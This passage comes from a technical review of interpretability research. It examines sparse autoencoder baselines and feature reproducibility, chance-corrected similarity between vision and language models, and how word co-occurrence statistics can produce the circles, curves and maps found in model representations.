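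Korznikov and colleagues summarize the other results as 0.69 against 0.72 for the fully trained SAE on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither did as well on the other test. Across three model layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. So training helps, though often not by much.

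The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a perpendicular component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If that component points along a true feature, the SAE feature has a cosine of 0.6 with the true feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this is about 29 standard deviations above chance. Such a partial match can be enough to do well on these tests, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a direction this close to its random start has almost no chance of matching a given true feature exactly. The encoder also trains freely in both versions with a restricted decoder, so it isn't surprising that many of their features are active on recognizable kinds of text.

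The fully frozen decoder is a better baseline, and its probing score undermines the use of probing as evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Small differences in these scores may not mean much in either direction. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and recommends dropping two of its measures. The other measures were noisier than expected when repeated on the same SAE, and worse than expected at distinguishing between SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

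A frozen decoder would also make a better null for the lobe test. Li and colleagues replaced the directions with random ones after measuring which features co-fire, which removed any relation between the two. With a frozen decoder, the directions are random from the start and the SAE learns when to use each one. To reconstruct activations from code, it should favor directions that happen to align with what those activations have in common. Features that co-fire on code would then have slightly similar directions, even though training never moved them. If the lobes of a normal SAE were no clearer than those of a frozen-decoder SAE, they would be a side effect of reconstruction and wouldn't show that the SAE had learned a special arrangement.

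### Whether two SAEs find the same features

If SAE features belong to the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should recover them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. The SAEs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to a feature in another SAE was at least 0.7. The best match among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14.

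About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at about 8%. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights instead, the stable share fell sharply, although many of the features still got high interpretability scores. So in this case reproducibility, unlike interpretability scores, distinguished the trained network from the random one.

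It also counts against the idea that normal SAEs mostly keep their random starting directions. If two soft-frozen SAEs start from unrelated directions and both learn the same feature as well as the constraint allows, their directions share only a component of length 0.6. Their cosine is then about 0.36, well below the threshold of 0.7, so the stable features in GPT-2 must have moved further from their starting directions than the constraint allows. This argument only works if the starting points are unrelated. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs, a design meant to be more stable, got their apparent advantage from starting values shared across runs.

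The share of stable features depends heavily on the SAE. In the GPT-2 study, an older design had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites Paulo and Belrose's matching rate of about 30% for large SAEs and reports 93.3% for its own SAE, which has only 15 features. Because a figure from one SAE can't be assumed to hold for another, anyone who presents a cluster of features should report how many of them reappear in a second run.

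Unstable features in GPT-2 appeared in the text less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. They were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. But they weren't just noise, because the unstable features of different SAEs together spanned closely matching subspaces, even though their individual directions differed.

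For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane can reconstruct any point in it with non-negative coefficients, and so can the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the other, so the two sets would count as completely different features, although they cover the same plane. In an artificial dataset with 80 features spread over the whole space and 20 confined to a plane, Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs nearly always recovered the 80, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

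Bhalla and colleagues use a similar argument to defend SAEs. They say that many concepts, such as days, colors and years, lie on curves or surfaces instead of single directions. In Llama 3.1-8B, individual SAE features covered small, overlapping parts of these shapes. Some were active for particular decades, and others for years ending in a particular digit. Two SAEs could divide the same curve in different places and both be right. On this view, we should expect single features to be unstable and to have weak steering effects, because each is only one piece of a larger shape. Bhalla and colleagues admit that current methods for putting the pieces back together are unreliable.

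If they are right, groups of features matter more than individual ones, and a lobe could be reproducible even if many of its features aren't. Researchers could test this by training a classifier to predict lobes from the feature directions in one SAE, then applying it to a second SAE trained from a different random start. Gerasimov and colleagues have already run a similar test with a classifier that separates unstable features from the rest, and it worked almost as well on other SAEs as on the one it was trained on. To run the test on lobes, researchers would need co-firing counts for the second SAE and would have to match its lobes to those of the first by the kinds of documents on which they are active.

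## Similarity between models after correction for chance

An SAE feature that reappears in a second SAE is unlikely to be an accident of the first, but it could still be an accident of the network both SAEs were trained on. Comparing separately trained networks tests for this. If models with different initializations, architectures and training data all place the same concepts near each other, the arrangement probably comes from something outside any one model, and an obvious candidate is the world their data describe.

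*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extended this argument to models that learn from different kinds of data. It treats images and text as two projections of the same reality and proposes that networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". It gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favors simple solutions.

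Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. They also gave vision models images from Wikipedia and language models the captions, then checked whether images with nearby representations had captions with nearby representations. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models. But the highest similarity score was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong or weak similarity.

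### Two measures of similarity

Two models can have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers usually compare the relations among the same n inputs instead of the vectors themselves. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts with the dot product of every pair of inputs in one model, after centring, including each input paired with itself. The other model gives a second list of n² numbers, and CKA is the cosine between the two lists. If X and Y hold the centred vectors of the two models, with one row per input, this equals

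CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. CKA is a global measure because distant pairs count as well as close ones.

The 0.16 is a mutual nearest-neighbor overlap score, which is a local measure of similarity. For each input, it compares the k closest inputs in one model with the k closest in the other, then averages the fraction that the two sets share across all inputs.

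### Wider models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA is positive even for unrelated models, and that it rises with their width, or number of dimensions. Suppose all the dimensions of X and Y are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The cross-covariance matrix XᵀY/(n − 1) has d_x·d_y entries, where d_x and d_y are the widths. Each entry is a sample covariance between two unrelated variables, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). The expected sum of squares, or cross-covariance energy, is therefore

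d_x·d_y/(n − 1).

Suppose two models represent n inputs as independent standard Gaussian vectors with d dimensions. The dot product of an input with itself is about d, so the n self-pairs contribute about nd² to the squared length of each model's list of dot products. The dot product of two different inputs has mean 0 and variance d, so the roughly n² other pairs contribute about n²d. When d = n, both contributions are about n³, so half of each list's squared length comes from self-pairs, which have similar values in both models, and half comes from unrelated noise. CKA is therefore near one half, even though the two models' representations are independent.

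For other widths, the same calculation gives d/(n + d). The comparisons by Gröger and colleagues had between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per input, so data like these would score between 0.16 and 0.89 by chance. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives this level as √(P_x·P_y)/(n − 1), where P_x and P_y are the two models' participation ratios, which measure their effective number of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and a ratio of 50 in each model, the chance level is about 0.05.

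Width also inflates the scores of models that really are similar. With Gaussian data, two models whose CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs score about 0.63 when the width d equals the number of inputs n, and about 0.92 when d = 8n.

Neighbor overlap doesn't have this problem. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbors in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbor in the other, so the expected overlap is

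k/(n − 1).

For k = 10 and n = 1,001, the score expected by chance is 0.01, whatever the width of the representations. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbors and 1,024 image–caption pairs, so a score of 0.16 means that the models shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbors, compared with 0.1 by chance.

### Deeper models get more chances

Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with ten layers each have 100 layer pairs, and two with 100 layers each have 10,000. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Neighboring layers are similar, which weakens the effect, but deeper models still get higher maximum scores by chance. Deeper models also tend to be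 wider, which raises the chance level of each score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by shuffling the captions:

1. Compare every vision layer with every language layer using the correct captions, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, compare all the layers again, and keep the new highest score. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
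3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 200 times. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the 191st of these 201 values, counting from the lowest, as the threshold τ.
4. Report max(0, (score − τ)/(1 − τ)), so that 0 means no better than the threshold and 1 still means a perfect match.

If the images and captions are unrelated, the real score is one more random draw, and it exceeds τ at most 5% of the time. Shuffling the captions, like shuffling the word pairs in earlier tests, leaves each set of vectors unchanged and breaks only the link between them. The procedure corrects for the choice of layers because the score for each shuffled comparison also comes from its best layer pair. Using the same shuffle for all layers in a comparison preserves the similarity among each model's layers. Correcting each layer pair first and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because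 the maximum still rises with model depth.

### What changes after the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
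| Procrustes (fit after rotating one set of points onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that global convergence largely disappears, while agreement about which inputs are near each other remains. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships". All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on the global measures too, but the corrected scores no longer rose steadily with capability.

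The fall from 0.65 to −0.01 in the table is difficult to attribute to width or depth unless the models' scores were almost identical to begin with. Unbiased CKA already corrects for the self-pairs, so its average after shuffling is zero at any width. Shi and colleagues' formula gives it a standard deviation of only about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. The threshold should therefore be close to zero even for the best of many layer pairs, and subtracting it should barely affect the trend.

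Gröger and colleagues also report that local distances, meaning how close neighbors are, don't match across models. They tested this with a version of CKA that replaces each dot product with exp(−distance²/2σ²). With σ = 0.1, the raw scores were near 1, but the corrected scores were about 0.

This test may have had little to measure. In a set of the same size, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found an average cosine of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbor in one vision model. For vectors of length 1, that is a squared distance of 0.4, and the formula gives exp(−20), or about two billionths. The score then depends almost entirely on pairs of an item with itself, which would explain why the raw values are near 1. At σ = 0.5, where neighbors affect the score, the corrected similarity was significant, though it leveled off and fell slightly for the largest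 models. The evidence that local distances differ between models is therefore weaker than the evidence that neighbors match.

### Did the correction remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that correcting the maximum over layers can itself hide global convergence. The layer with the best real score may not be the one with the highest chance level, but the threshold depends mostly on the latter. Here is an invented example with two layer pairs, A and B:

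| | Score at A | Chance at A | Score at B | Chance at B | Corrected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Larger model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Agreement at A improves from 0.40 to 0.50 while its chance level stays the same. But the threshold comes from B, so the corrected maximum falls. On the LLaMA-1 models, Shi and colleagues found that the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, either middle or final ones, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. The shuffling test is still valid for checking whether two models are more similar than chance, but ranking models by the corrected maximum is riskier.

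CKA can also miss agreement on the order of distances. If one model stretches large distances more than the other, every input can keep the same neighbors while CKA falls. Shi and colleagues prove that two training objectives can have this effect in a simple model, even when both learn the same underlying relation.

### How local the agreement is

In a set of 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbors are about 1% of the set and may share only a broad category with it, such as cars. Koepke and colleagues added more images and captions, which made the ten nearest neighbors much closer. The overlap between a vision model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large set, a vision model may match a photo of a car with photos of other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make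 of car.

The harder test doesn't fully explain the fall, because overlap for the single nearest neighbor fell by a factor of about 50 between vision and language models, but by a factor of no more than 2 between two vision models or two language models. When k was kept at 1% of the set as the set grew, the overlap between vision and language models was stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is mostly agreement on coarse categories.

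Their results on ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, suggest that detailed captions let vision and language models also agree on some differences within a category. They used long captions that Google's Gemini wrote from the images, and measured agreement by correlating the rank order of distances in the two models. Within single categories, agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level between vision models, compared with 51–58% over the whole set. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

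Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continues in newer language models. They fitted a line to 19 older models and used it to predict the neighbor overlap of 36 recent ones. When they measured capability by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the recent models' average overlap. It still had some predictive value for two tests closer to ordinary language modeling. With corrected CKA, the line failed on all six tests. However, they also corrected a maximum over layers, so Shi and colleagues' objection may apply.

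### Agreement between language models

Language models' representations are much more similar to one another. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared 23 models from six families using unbiased CKA and the shuffling test. It put about 300 words into fixed prompts such as "Thinking of the following concept". For most pairs, CKA at matching depths was above 0.7 until a modest drop near the final layers. The three Ministral models are not independent, since they are pruned and retrained versions of a larger Mistral model, but unrelated pairs such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 also had similar representations.

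Two language models given the same words could have similar representations without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. The higher score for untrained models shows that a high CKA isn't evidence of learning. It doesn't show that the trained models are similar for the same reason, because the similarity may reflect spelling in untrained models and meaning in trained ones. Shuffling can't distinguish these cases, since it removes both kinds of similarity.

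Hu and colleagues have a better control for this. When they scrambled the words of the prompts but kept the same tokens, agreement fell substantially. The models also agreed more with one another than with word2vec or GloVe, from which they conclude that co-occurrence can't explain the agreement. That conclusion is too strong, because language models, unlike those embeddings, also learn from word order and longer passages, and training on similar text could give two models all of that in common.

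### What shared neighborhoods support

If joy is near delight and fear is near panic in many models, the pairs are unlikely to be an accident of one model. But each word could keep its nearest neighbor even if we moved joy and delight from the opposite side of the space to a place beside fear and panic. Shared neighborhoods therefore support claims about clusters and close similarity, but not claims that joy is opposite to sadness, that capitals form parallelograms with their countries, or that emotions lie on a circle.

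Similarity between models, even after correction for chance, doesn't show that their clusters match the world. Language models learn from much of the same web text, so they can share its gaps and biases. For example, a second model trained on similar text might cluster the names of African countries together, as BERT did. That would be good evidence that the pattern comes from the text, but it would reveal little about the countries themselves.

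Agreement with a vision model that never learned from text is stronger evidence, because the two models can't have learned it from the same sentences. But a language model is likely to place captions with the word "footballer" close together, and a vision model is likely to place photographs of footballers close together because they show grass and similar clothes. Replacing the language model with a count of the words in each caption would show how much of the overlap comes from such surface similarities. Another test would shuffle captions only among images of the same category. Any overlap above that baseline would have to come from differences within the category.

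## What word co-occurrence alone predicts

Co-occurrence counts can also serve as a baseline for the striking shapes that researchers have found inside language models. When researchers plot the vectors for the months along their two main axes, the months form a circle in calendar order. The vectors for years of history lie on a curve. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. They described such representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model". But months, years and places that are close together also tend to appear together in text, and this may be enough to produce all three patterns.

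### From word counts to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle, the curve and the map from one property of text. They start with a table that has a row and a column for every word. The entry for words i and j is approximately their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))],

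where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. The entry is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, traces the use of such counts to a hypothesis from the 1950s that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts.

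Training word2vec roughly amounts to finding word vectors whose dot products match this table. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can match only the table's strongest patterns, which are its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only scaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. If the eigenvector has length 1, each word's coordinate on the corresponding axis is √λ times the word's number in the list.

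Four seasons are enough to show where the circle comes from. Suppose each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite season. The winter row is then (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), and the other rows are the same numbers shifted along. This table has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
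| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The constant pattern adds the same amount to every season, so centring removes it. The next two patterns have equal eigenvalues, so they place the seasons on a circle in the right order, with winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The alternating pattern moves winter and summer 0.22 above the plane and spring and autumn 0.22 below it, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues find a similar saddle for the months.

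The order comes entirely from the difference between 0.5 and 0.2. If every pair of seasons had an entry of 0.5, the last three eigenvalues would all be 0.5, and the seasons would form a tetrahedron with no order. Centring also changes the cosine between winter and summer from 0.2 to −0.78, which makes them look like opposites, although the table shows only that they appear together less often than adjacent seasons do.

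With more points on the cycle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. This holds whenever the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, which is nearly true in Wikipedia. If the association also fades smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. For a cycle of length 2 and an association that fades as exp(−distance/σ), the wave that completes n cycles per year has a height proportional to

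1/√(1 + σ²π²n²).

With σ = 1, the twice-a-year waves are about half as high as the once-a-year waves. The two main axes are therefore a sine and a cosine with a one-year period, which together trace a circle. The faster waves add ripples in other dimensions.

Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles, and the two slowest waves trace an open curve. For places, the waves are two-dimensional and vary slowly across the map.

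The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude from these waves. The probe computes a sum of the waves, and a sum of enough sine waves approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probe's squared error that is proportional to 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places, where r is the number of leading axes the probe can use. A few dozen axes can therefore give good predictions, even though no single axis is a timeline.

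### How well the waves match real models

Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and compared them with activations from Gemma 2 2B, given prompts such as "The month of the year is January". They used the Wikipedia counts to estimate how quickly the association fades, then predicted the shapes from that estimate. The predicted circle for months and curve for years closely resembled those in the word vectors and in Gemma. Most of these comparisons are between plots. The theory usually predicts the relative heights of the waves correctly, but not their overall scale.

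For the 48 contiguous US states, one study assumed that the association between two states depends only on the distance between their centers. This assumption predicts slow waves, which also appeared in Wikipedia word vectors, Google's text embedding model EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, the study left out the main axis, which separated states whose names take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

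The fit fails in some places. The curve of years in the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. May lies off the circle of months because the word is also a verb. In Gemma, May stays off the circle in every layer when the prompt is just the name of the month, but moves onto it when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. A static word vector is the same in every context, so May's place on Gemma's circle depends on processing the context.

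The match doesn't prove that co-occurrence produced Gemma's circle. Any measure of similarity that depends only on the distance between two months has sine waves as its eigenvectors, so sources of similarity other than co-occurrence could also produce a circle. The theory shows that word counts are sufficient to produce one, but showing that they are the cause in Gemma would require training a language model on altered text.

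### A circle without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues altered the statistics for word vectors. In the co-occurrence table, they set every entry for a pair of months to the value for unrelated words and left the other entries alone. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but deleting those sentences would have been a harsher test, because it would also have removed other words that appear near the months in those sentences.

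The researchers erased the co-occurrence entries for pairs of months, then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. They left May out when choosing the axes. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the erased entries.

The information must have come from other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. The circle still appeared when the researchers kept only the 12 months and 10 highly seasonal words. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not produce the circle.

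In the four-season example, we can add four helper words, say "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", one for each season. Each helper relates to the seasons, and to the other helpers, exactly as its own season originally related to the four seasons. If we then set all the entries between seasons to zero, the three largest eigenvalues of the new table are 3.56, 1.29 and 1.29. The equal pair again puts the seasons on a circle in the right order, with a radius of 0.42 instead of 0.63. Real text has many more than four seasonal words, so erasing a few entries has much less effect.

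*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, applies the same approach to parallelograms. It assumes that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and that each attribute affects a word's neighbors independently. Independent effects multiply, so their logarithms add, and each attribute contributes a separate term to the PMI. If royalty contributes 0.6 when two words agree on it and −0.6 when they don't, and sex likewise contributes 0.2 or −0.2, the PMI of king and queen is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The dot products of the vectors (±0.77, ±0.45) reproduce all the PMI values for king, queen, man and woman, and the vectors form an exact rectangle.

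Korchinski and colleagues then erased the entries for the related pairs themselves, such as king and queen, from a table based on Wikipedia, and accuracy on analogy questions barely fell. But real word vectors are much further from parallelograms than this theory predicts. Even for inflection, the offsets that Fournier and colleagues measured had an average cosine of only about 0.3. Independent attributes can explain why offsets share a direction, but real attributes evidently affect a word's neighbors less regularly than the theory assumes.

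### Bags of words in a small space

Prieto and colleagues found clusters and circles in a network trained without word order. Their autoencoder learned to compress and reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training. They judged this from UMAP plots, which can exaggerate clusters. The evidence for circles is stronger, because the months formed a circle both in the learned vectors and in an ordinary principal component analysis of the word lists.

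The reason lies in how the network reconstructs a word. If wᵢ is the vector for word i and fᵢ is 1 when the word is present, the reconstruction before the ReLU is

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + (sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ over all j ≠ i) + bᵢ.

If related words have similar vectors, the middle term helps, as it did for "December" and "Christmas", so each vector can be shorter. Storing 10,000 words separately takes a total squared length of about 10,000, while keeping only the 200 strongest patterns takes about 200. Weight decay therefore favors arrangements that use the correlations.

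The network relied heavily on context for some words. It reconstructed "Beatles" fairly well in real passages but hardly at all when the word appeared alone, and other words in the passage improved the reconstruction 81% of the time.

The number of available dimensions also changes the shape. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With the same correlations, it stored them as opposite pairs in six to ten dimensions and made them all perpendicular in 12. Similarly, with real words, the months became almost perpendicular as the autoencoder grew, while the Roman numerals were still in order. A missing circle is therefore weak evidence that a network hasn't learned the order of the months.

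Circles and maps can also appear without differences in co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to answer questions about the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, such as whether Seattle is northwest of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. Yet a linear probe could predict the coordinates of cities it hadn't seen with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. This network learned a map because the task required one, so finding a map in a model isn't enough to show that it came from co-occurrence.

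### Static vectors on the same places and people

Gurnee and Tegmark knew that other researchers had recovered geography from word embeddings. They objected that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, therefore ran static vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's own data, which includes 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. These are the results for the places and people that all four sets of vectors cover:

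| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Wikipedia2Vec learns a vector for each article from the words around links to it and from the articles it shares links with. It has two advantages over the language models. Barenholtz supplies the right article, while a language model has to work out from the name which place or person it refers to, and the dataset comes from Wikipedia2Vec's training text. But Wikipedia2Vec doesn't process the name, so its scores show how much geography and history a fixed set of word associations can contain.

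The probe can use indirect clues to longitude. In GloVe, the names of places further east were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places further west were more similar to the names of American universities.

R² understates the gap between the static vectors and the language models. Guessing the average position of the correct country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so identifying the country is enough for a high score. Wikipedia2Vec and Pythia have nearly the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. Barenholtz's conclusion that the static vectors match Pythia on coordinates is therefore true of R² but not of median error.

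Llama-2 also contains some local geography that GloVe lacks. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, a new probe's predictions still correlated at 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude within countries. Also removing what GloVe could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39.

In a harder test, Barenholtz trained the probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. With every set of vectors, the probes did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places. The wave theory suggests that even a model with a good map could fail this test, because a probe that adds up waves to fit a straight line in one region won't necessarily continue that line in another.

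Barenholtz also applied the baseline to emotions, using 709 stories that another researcher had generated with Sofroniew and colleagues' prompt, which forbids naming the emotion. Averaged static vectors still identified the correct emotion out of 12 for 41–51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% by chance. Banning the word "grief" leaves most of the words associated with grief available, so the ban doesn't show that a vector represents the concept rather than those words. The baseline has no bearing on the steering results.

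### Mathematical concepts and their vocabulary

Comparing concept vectors with the vocabulary of the same texts is most informative when the relations between the concepts are exact. Gangloff made this comparison in November 2026 for 201 mathematical concepts. About half are structures, such as groups, rings and metric spaces, and the rest include theorems, proof techniques and specific objects such as the integers. An inclusion graph links each structure to the ones that generalize it, so fields are linked to rings through several intermediate structures.

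Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. It was prompted not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts named it. Gangloff built each concept vector from the activations at the last token of these texts and subtracted the average over all concepts.

For the baseline, he counted the words and pairs of adjacent words in each text, gave more weight to terms that few texts contain, and compressed the counts to 512 numbers. He then averaged and subtracted in the same way. The table compares the results across four language models. The first two rows give the probability of ranking a random pair correctly.

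| Test | Concept vectors | Word statistics | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about a concept score above other texts | 0.72–0.79 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| A structure's generalizations score above unrelated structures at the same distance | 0.49–0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The direction of inclusion comes out right | 54–59% | 47% | 50% |
| Cosine between offsets that add the same requirement, such as commutativity | 0.03–0.06 | 0.17 | About 0 |

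Both methods reflected distance in the graph. In one model, texts about a structure scored 0.42 on a generalization three steps away, 0.34 at four steps and 0.26 at five, on a scale where the generalization's own texts score 1. Scores from word statistics also declined with distance. When Gangloff used word statistics to predict a model's scores, the prediction errors did not fall with distance, except at one layer of one model, where word statistics predicted almost nothing. The concept vectors therefore give no evidence that the models' arrangement of these structures reflects more than vocabulary.

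The comparison in the first row of the table slightly favors word statistics, because they use the whole text and the concept vectors use one token. Averaging the activations over all the tokens raised the models' result to 0.95–0.97. But averaging the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, gave 0.90–0.91 in the same test.

The failure to find the direction of inclusion is less surprising than it looks. Write v_c for the vector of concept c. The score of c's texts on another concept d is roughly

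(v_c·v_d) / ‖v_d‖².

The score in the other direction has the same dot product in the numerator but ‖v_c‖² in the denominator. If the dot product is positive, comparing the two scores only shows which vector is longer. In Park and colleagues' geometry, the more general concept has the shorter vector, so the test would succeed. Gangloff's result means that general structures don't reliably have shorter vectors. Cosine similarity can't show the direction because it is the same in both orders.

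Similarly, counts of single words can't distinguish "every field is a ring" from "every ring is a field", because both contain the same words. A language model can also use word order. Gangloff tested the closely related question of whether a model can identify which objects belong to which structures. For example, S₃, the set of ways to rearrange three things, is a group but isn't abelian, because doing two rearrangements in a different order can change the result.

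Gangloff trained a probe to predict whether statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group" were true, and tested it on structures absent from its training. It ranked true statements above near misses about 85% of the time in the smaller of two models and 98% in the larger. A probe on word counts scored 20% in the same test. Gangloff also compared pairs of objects that differ on one structure, such as the integers and S₃ for "abelian group". The first probe got at least 66 of 72 comparisons right in the smaller model and all 72 in the larger.

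Concept vectors can capture some of this information if researchers build them differently. Gangloff asked questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and took the activations at the object's name. For each structure, he subtracted the average activation for non-members from the average for members. On held-out objects, these vectors ranked members above non-members 82–89% of the time, compared with 44–52% for ordinary concept vectors. So the difference of means can work, and the problem is the usual choice of texts and token. However, when he scored texts about the objects instead, the new vectors still got at most two of the six closest contrasts right.

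Steering gave only weak support to the ordinary concept vectors. In the larger model, adding or subtracting the vector of a more general concept had the intended effect only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 times the typical length of an activation. At higher strengths the text became incoherent. Within this range, steering mostly affected the model's internal state rather than its text. On prompts about everyday calculations, steering at a strength of 0.55 moved the model's own score for the concept by 0.21 standard deviations, but a second language model, used as a judge, rated the concept as no more present in the text. Inserting one real sentence about the concept moved the score by only 0.15 standard deviations, but the judge detected it.

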